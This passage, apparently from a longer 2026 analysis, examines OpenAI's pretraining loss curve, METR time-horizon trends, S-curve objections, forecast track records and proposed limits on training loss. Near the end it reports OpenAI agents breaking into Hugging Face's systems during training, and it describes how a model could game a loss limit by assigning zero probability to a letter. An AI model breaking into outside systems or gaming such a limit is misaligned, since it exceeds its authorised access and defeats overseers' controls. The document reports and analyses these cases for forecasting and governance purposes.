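An uncorrected switch would therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later bend look sharper than it was. It could not have caused the 2026 fall, which came long after the switch.

The choice of test data is a more serious concern. OpenAI tests on code, and laboratories have had strong reasons to improve their models' coding. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its pretraining data in 2026, its loss on this test would fall even if its models became no better at predicting history books. Raschka expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from deciding how much code to include.

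The training data might also have come to include code that resembles OpenAI's own, such as functions its engineers had copied between projects. Microsoft's result is evidence against this explanation, because a model from another company also scored far below GPT-4.5 on the same test. The result doesn't rule out the explanation entirely, since Microsoft has long been OpenAI's partner. It also doesn't resolve the first concern, because both companies may have trained on more code.

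I think the fall in loss is probably real, but it may be smaller on other text than on code. OpenAI could check this by testing the same base models on several kinds of new writing.

### Old investments or new help from AI

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

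Steady research can produce a sudden fall in loss if its results arrive together. Suppose researchers find enough improvements each year to lower the loss by 0.04, but the company builds its products on the same base model for three years. When it trains a new one, the loss drops by 0.12 at once. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of 0.041 a year. Steady research and a long delay could therefore account for much of the pattern.

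GPT-4.5 supports the idea of a delay. According to Zvi, its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, which would mean that OpenAI could reach that level in February 2025 but did not return to it in its main series until 2026. Part of the delay may have been due to hardware, because a very large model is cheap to run only on tightly linked chips with enough memory to hold it, and OpenAI may not have had enough of these until 2026.

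But delay is not the whole explanation. If the achievable loss had fallen by 0.041 a year since GPT-4, it would have been about 0.83 by February 2025, whereas GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876. OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.066 a year from then until November 2026. Even counting only record lows, progress became about four times as fast, though this is a smaller acceleration than in METR's fit to all the released models.

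More compute probably contributed. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 9.5 times in all. Even if only a modest share went to pretraining, OpenAI could train a new base model with far more compute than it used for GPT-4.

Anthropic's experience suggests that better methods can matter more than larger training runs. Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, and IT之家 adds that many used much less. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so most of these models used less than five times GPT-4's compute, and less than a fifth of Grok 4's. Outsiders had often assumed that Anthropic's training runs were much larger. These figures cover only Anthropic, so they can't explain OpenAI's curve, but they show that a laboratory can advance the frontier without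 the largest training runs.

AI's own contribution is the explanation that matters most for forecasts, but it is unlikely to have started the bend. A model released in February 2026 was designed and trained in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI could have contributed more to the base models of late 2026, and OpenAI says it did.

METR gives AI a much larger role at Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary, AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up there. The two estimates are compatible because METR's covers the improvement of finished models at Anthropic, while OpenAI's covers its own pretraining loss over the whole of 2026. Both depend on evidence that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has one reason to exaggerate AI's role, since Pachocki is warning that AI may soon transform pretraining research, so its statement that the role is small is somewhat more credible.

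The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If the fall in loss came mainly from a backlog of research and compute, it should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is increasingly responsible, the fall could continue at this pace or become steeper. But a slowdown alone wouldn't show that the backlog had run out, because loss also falls more slowly as it approaches its floor.

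### Loss against compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would distinguish between some of these explanations. If OpenAI simply trained larger models with the same methods, the 2026 models would lie farther to the right on the same scaling curve as the earlier ones. If the gains came from better methods or data, the 2026 models would lie below that curve, with a lower loss than expected for their compute.

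The chart would also show whether the fall was impressive. The corrected Chinchilla formula, in which the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, gives a rough idea of how much effective compute a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 requires. The answer depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which Pachocki says nobody knows:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
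|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | About 125 times |

The exponent comes from models trained on general text, so it may be wrong for code. But the table shows that little can be learned from the loss without knowing the compute. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, the total increase by November 2026 would be about 370-fold, and even the largest figure in the table would be disappointing. If compute had grown only tenfold over the same period, the last row would imply that methods and data had become more than 12 times as efficient.

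Reports said that GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, improved less than people had hoped, and its loss was only 0.034 below GPT-4's. Whether this drop was smaller than expected from the scaling law depends on how much compute OpenAI used and on the law's floor, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute.

Even a complete chart of loss against compute could not separate AI's ideas from those of human researchers, because both would lower the curve in the same way. To separate them, OpenAI would have to list the main changes behind the 2026 models, record when each was proposed and by which person or model, and measure how much each one reduced loss. Researchers can measure this by training otherwise identical models with and without a change. Tests on small models may miss gains that appear only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier innovations, so some tests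 would require large models and be expensive.

### The wall and the smooth curve

Loss kept falling, contrary to the claim that it had stopped. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to about 0.76 in less than two years, and Raschka reasonably takes the series as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. Possible flaws in the test could change the size of the improvement, but only very large ones would eliminate it.

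The claim that larger base models were a poor use of money in 2024 and 2025 holds up much better. OpenAI's released models improved greatly in that period with almost no change in loss, and GPT-4.5 was less capable than o3 despite its better pretraining. People who saw few gains from pretraining at the time described the products accurately, but they mistook a pause in the use of pretraining for a limit on what it could do. Sutskever's point about internet text remains open, because a developer can lower the loss with better methods or more code even while ordinary text is running out.

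The loss records are also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress follows one smooth curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time and began to fall quickly only in 2026. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and, if they had extended the plateau, would also have failed to predict the 2026 drop.

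This is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, data and model size rather than to dates. If compute grew by the same factor every year, loss would fall fastest at the start and the curve would gradually flatten. OpenAI's curve instead plateaued after GPT-4 and then steepened, so its inputs or methods did not improve steadily from one released model to the next. Capabilities kept rising through the plateau because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied the gains that pretraining did not. A smooth trend in overall ability can therefore depend on a new source of improvement arriving when an older one slows down, and no scaling law guarantees that it will arrive in time.

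## How far measured capability trends can be extrapolated

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years while the models became much more capable, so forecasters rarely extrapolate from loss. Most instead extrapolate from measured capability, usually METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen steadily for years, but the same data are consistent with very different futures. Records from inside OpenAI and Google also show AI agents reliably completing only much shorter tasks than METR's time horizon suggests.

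### How METR builds its trend

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, describe METR's procedure in detail:

1. METR designed 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it lacked enough valid times and used an expert's value.
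3. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

4. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The left side of the formula is zero when $p$ is one half, so the 50% horizon is the length at which $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. If $t$ is in hours, $\alpha = 3.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the horizon is 16 hours. At 80% success the left side is $\ln 4$, so the same values give a horizon of 4.8 hours. The method uses release dates only in the last step, so it does not assume exponential growth.

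| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first five figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the sixth comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). The last figure, which is less precise, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information. The Information also reported that horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months. METR published that update on 20 November 2026.

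Epoch estimates that its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Forecasters use a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the match with METR's latest pace is not independent confirmation.

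### The choice of starting year

In January 2026 METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Starting from 16 hours, these lead to very different forecasts:

| Models included | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 110 hours | 760 hours |
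| Since 2024 | 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |

After two years, the first row reaches tasks that would take a person working 40 hours a week about five weeks, and the last row reaches tasks that would take that person more than two years.

No statistical test can determine which row to use. The long series includes years before reasoning models existed, so its trend may be too slow for the present. Extrapolating from the short series assumes that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue, and people chose the series' starting date after seeing the speed-up. The short series also contains few models. When METR first suggested in 2025 that the pace had increased, its estimate was based on only six, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

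The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check on the three rates because it came out about half a year after Mythos Preview. At those rates, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would have grown to 30, 42 or 66 hours by then. Astra's result, a working week, is closest to the middle figure, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and didn't consider the 16-hour figure reliable.

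### Why values above 16 hours were unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026, the best models could do nearly every task in the suite, leaving too few failures to show where their success rate fell to half. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes. METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

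Thin task coverage had already distorted a result in 2025. METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole fitted curve down. The post counts only 14 samples in the range that mattered for comparing leading models and argues that people were drawing large conclusions from them.

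*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that take people far longer, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older suite. Paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so for longer tasks METR must rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for these errors. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every estimate is twice the true time, every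 horizon is also twice as long as it should be, so correcting the error halves the horizons without changing how fast they double.

The trend's slope would look too shallow if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### What a doubling means

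Equal increases in task length may not represent equal gains in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

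Most of the rise in horizon from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls in that flat stretch, so it overstates how much the models improved. Horizons doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, where difficulty was rising normally again. The flat stretch therefore cannot explain the recent pace, and correcting for it makes the later acceleration look larger.

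A more general objection is that no scale of capability has a natural unit. Suppose a test has tasks that take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each new model solves one more than the last. The same results then show linear growth in the number of tasks solved and exponential growth in the length of the longest task solved. Similarly, steady growth in ECI points corresponds to steady doubling of the time horizon.

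The objection matters little for forecasts about particular tasks, because whether an AI can do a week's programming by a given date doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. It matters more for claims about acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents about the same improvement for a strong model as for a weak one.

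### The S-curve objection

Sceptics often respond to exponential charts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, with growth slowing as it approaches some limit. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this slowdown had already begun.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had also tried an S-curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

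The S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. It measures errors in units of time, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms, so the few newest models determine almost the entire result. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not rigorous, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it. They call continued exponential growth plausible, though the conference version of their paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

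Measured time horizons soon exceeded the ceiling implied by this S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed in June 2025. The leading model's horizon was then between o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's 3 hours, so the ceiling couldn't have been much above 6 hours. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Mythos Preview at about 16.

The same paper also models a horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model curve reached its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one starts to level off. The two-curve model fits OpenAI's loss records quite well up to 2025 but badly in 2026, because it assumes that base capability levels off once, whereas the loss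 started falling faster again.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that AI progress must slow down eventually but argues that this gives no reason to expect the slowdown now. He cites United Nations forecasters, who repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters, who repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. His main example is the Pennsylvania S-curve, because the next model released departed from it.

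He also gives an example that supports the other side. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had reason to pay for another generation.

For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, by which a process of unknown cause should last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is $a$ years old, the chance that it ends within the next $x$ years is then

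$$1 - \frac{a}{a+x}$$

Counting from 2019, the trend is seven years old, so it has a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within seven.

The answer depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change in 2024. Under this rule, a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of changing again within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the rule justifies a wider range of forecasts, not a forecast of slower progress. Lindy's Law is also meant for cases where nothing else is known about a trend, and a good deal is known about how long chips, power and money can keep growing.

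### Why early data cannot locate a bend

The Pennsylvania researchers' mistake was hard to avoid, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. If $E(t)$ is exponential growth and $K$ is the ceiling, the S-curve is

$$h(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/K}$$

While $E$ is much smaller than $K$, the denominator is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. Take a horizon of about 16 hours that doubles every four months:

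| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 14.5 hours |
| After one year | 128 hours | 113 hours | 71 hours |
| After two years | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 138 hours |

The three curves differ by at most 9% today, which is far less than the measurement uncertainty, since the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. After two years, the curves differ by a factor of seven. By the time the bend is clear in the data, much of the slowdown has already happened.

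The same problem affects people who expect progress to speed up. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fitted to METR's data matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. To choose among them, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how fast compute can grow or whether AI research speeds itself up.

### How forecasts have fared

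Extrapolating METR's first published trend gave a forecast that was too low. In its original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025), METR estimated that the leading time horizon was about 50 minutes and was doubling about every seven months, though it noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 5 hours eighteen months later, but GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, eight times as long.

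Some specialists underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic before it saw the company's data. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR estimated about 2 times.

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its chart showed AI by late 2026 completing tasks that take several months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, so a 40-hour horizon falls short by at least a factor of eight, or three doublings, which take nearly a year at the current pace. But the scenario was too slow on research. Zvi notes that METR's twofold speed-up came several months earlier than the scenario predicted.

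Measured task lengths ended up between the plain extrapolation and the scenario in which AI accelerates its own development. These prominent forecasts show that informed people can be wrong by a factor of eight within 18 months, which is about the gap between the fastest and slowest of METR's three trends over that time. There are too few of them to show whether future forecasts will be too high or too low.

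### Much shorter horizons in real work

All of these comparisons use benchmark tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares forecasts from benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. In November 2026 he calculated that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on the ECI and METR's chart implied roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

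Part of this gap comes from whose time METR counts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its two-hour tasks as those a newcomer to a project could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster, up to ten times according to Naam. A factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap unexplained, equal to six or seven months of progress at the current pace, while a factor of three would leave a gap of more than tenfold.

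An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons other than length. Suppose agents fail a quarter of a company's tasks at every length and do the rest perfectly. Their success rate is then 75% even on one-minute tasks, so they have no 80% horizon. OpenAI's data seem to fit a less extreme version of this pattern. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

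Naam's more important claim is that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. At 80% success, he finds, OpenAI's horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But success on longer tasks rose quickly, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
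| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two March figures, we estimate that agents then succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of a little over an hour and a half. By October, they reached 35% on tasks of about six hours. The task length at that success rate doubled roughly every four months, much like METR's benchmark trend.

These findings are compatible because agents can get better at long tasks of the kinds they already handle while still failing at enough other work to keep the 80% horizon short. The figures are estimates, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

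Naam shows convincingly that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can reliably do several hours of a researcher's work. His argument that the trend itself is misleading is weaker, because it depends on the choice of 80%.

### Tidy tasks and reliable results

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further than Naam. He thinks the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and mistakes in them rarely have consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human engineers small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the tasks test skills that laboratories deliberately train, so a rising horizon may partly reflect training aimed at this sort of problem.

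METR agrees that its tasks are unlike most work, but says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It adds that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. The trends in other fields answer the charge that the growth is peculiar to METR's own tasks, but not the concern about work that no program can score. METR addressed that concern in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in coding therefore can't be used to predict when research will be automated, because research includes choosing what to study.

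Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He says that success half the time is not reliability, and that METR's old suite still had room to test models at 80% or 95%. He is right about reliability, but METR can't get a trustworthy 80% horizon from the same curve, because the curve has only two adjustable constants. In the earlier example, a 16-hour horizon at 50% went with 4.8 hours at 80%. Suppose a new model succeeds more often than that one on the longest tasks and performs the same on the rest. The curve becomes flatter, say with $\beta = 0.6$ and a 50% horizon of 20 hours, and the 80% horizon drops to 4 hours, even though the new model is no worse at any task. METR (2026) acknowledges this flaw and suggests a more flexible curve.

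METR has also tried a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, which doesn't rely on pass or fail. It is the budget at which spending on an AI or a human would produce the same improvement. Below it, the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An agent with a time horizon of many hours may therefore still be a poor substitute for a researcher once the easy improvements have been made. However, this was one task, and the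 cost of human work is very uncertain.

### Pauses and limits on loss

Every forecast above assumes that developers keep training the best models they can, but in 2026 they sometimes chose not to. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards.

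Short pauses in progress barely show in the trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week halt leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. A six-month halt would leave them at less than a third of their expected length.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a potentially longer limit, under which developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. At the 2026 rate, the loss of OpenAI's models would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the level at which Pachocki expects new abilities. Even a half-year limit could therefore delay those abilities.

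Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they think other ways of slowing down are better. One of their worries is cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and because $-\ln 0$ is infinite, so is the model's loss. The model would comply with any limit but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The limit also doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, and they think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

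Their other main concern is that developers can keep finding better methods and buying chips while the limit holds. If effective compute grows 15-fold during a one-year limit, a developer can use all of it as soon as the limit ends, and the reducible loss would suddenly drop by 38% under the corrected Chinchilla formula. Someone who stole the methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump earlier. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still think a limit on loss alone would help, because the delay would be harmful overall only if the later rush did more harm than the extra time did good, and developers could lift the limit gradually.

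Such a limit would look much like the top of an S-curve. Time horizons would level off, or at least grow more slowly, and an analyst with only METR's chart could not tell whether the cause was an agreement or a technical ceiling. The difference would appear only after the agreement ended, when stored-up progress could bring horizons close to the old trend within months.
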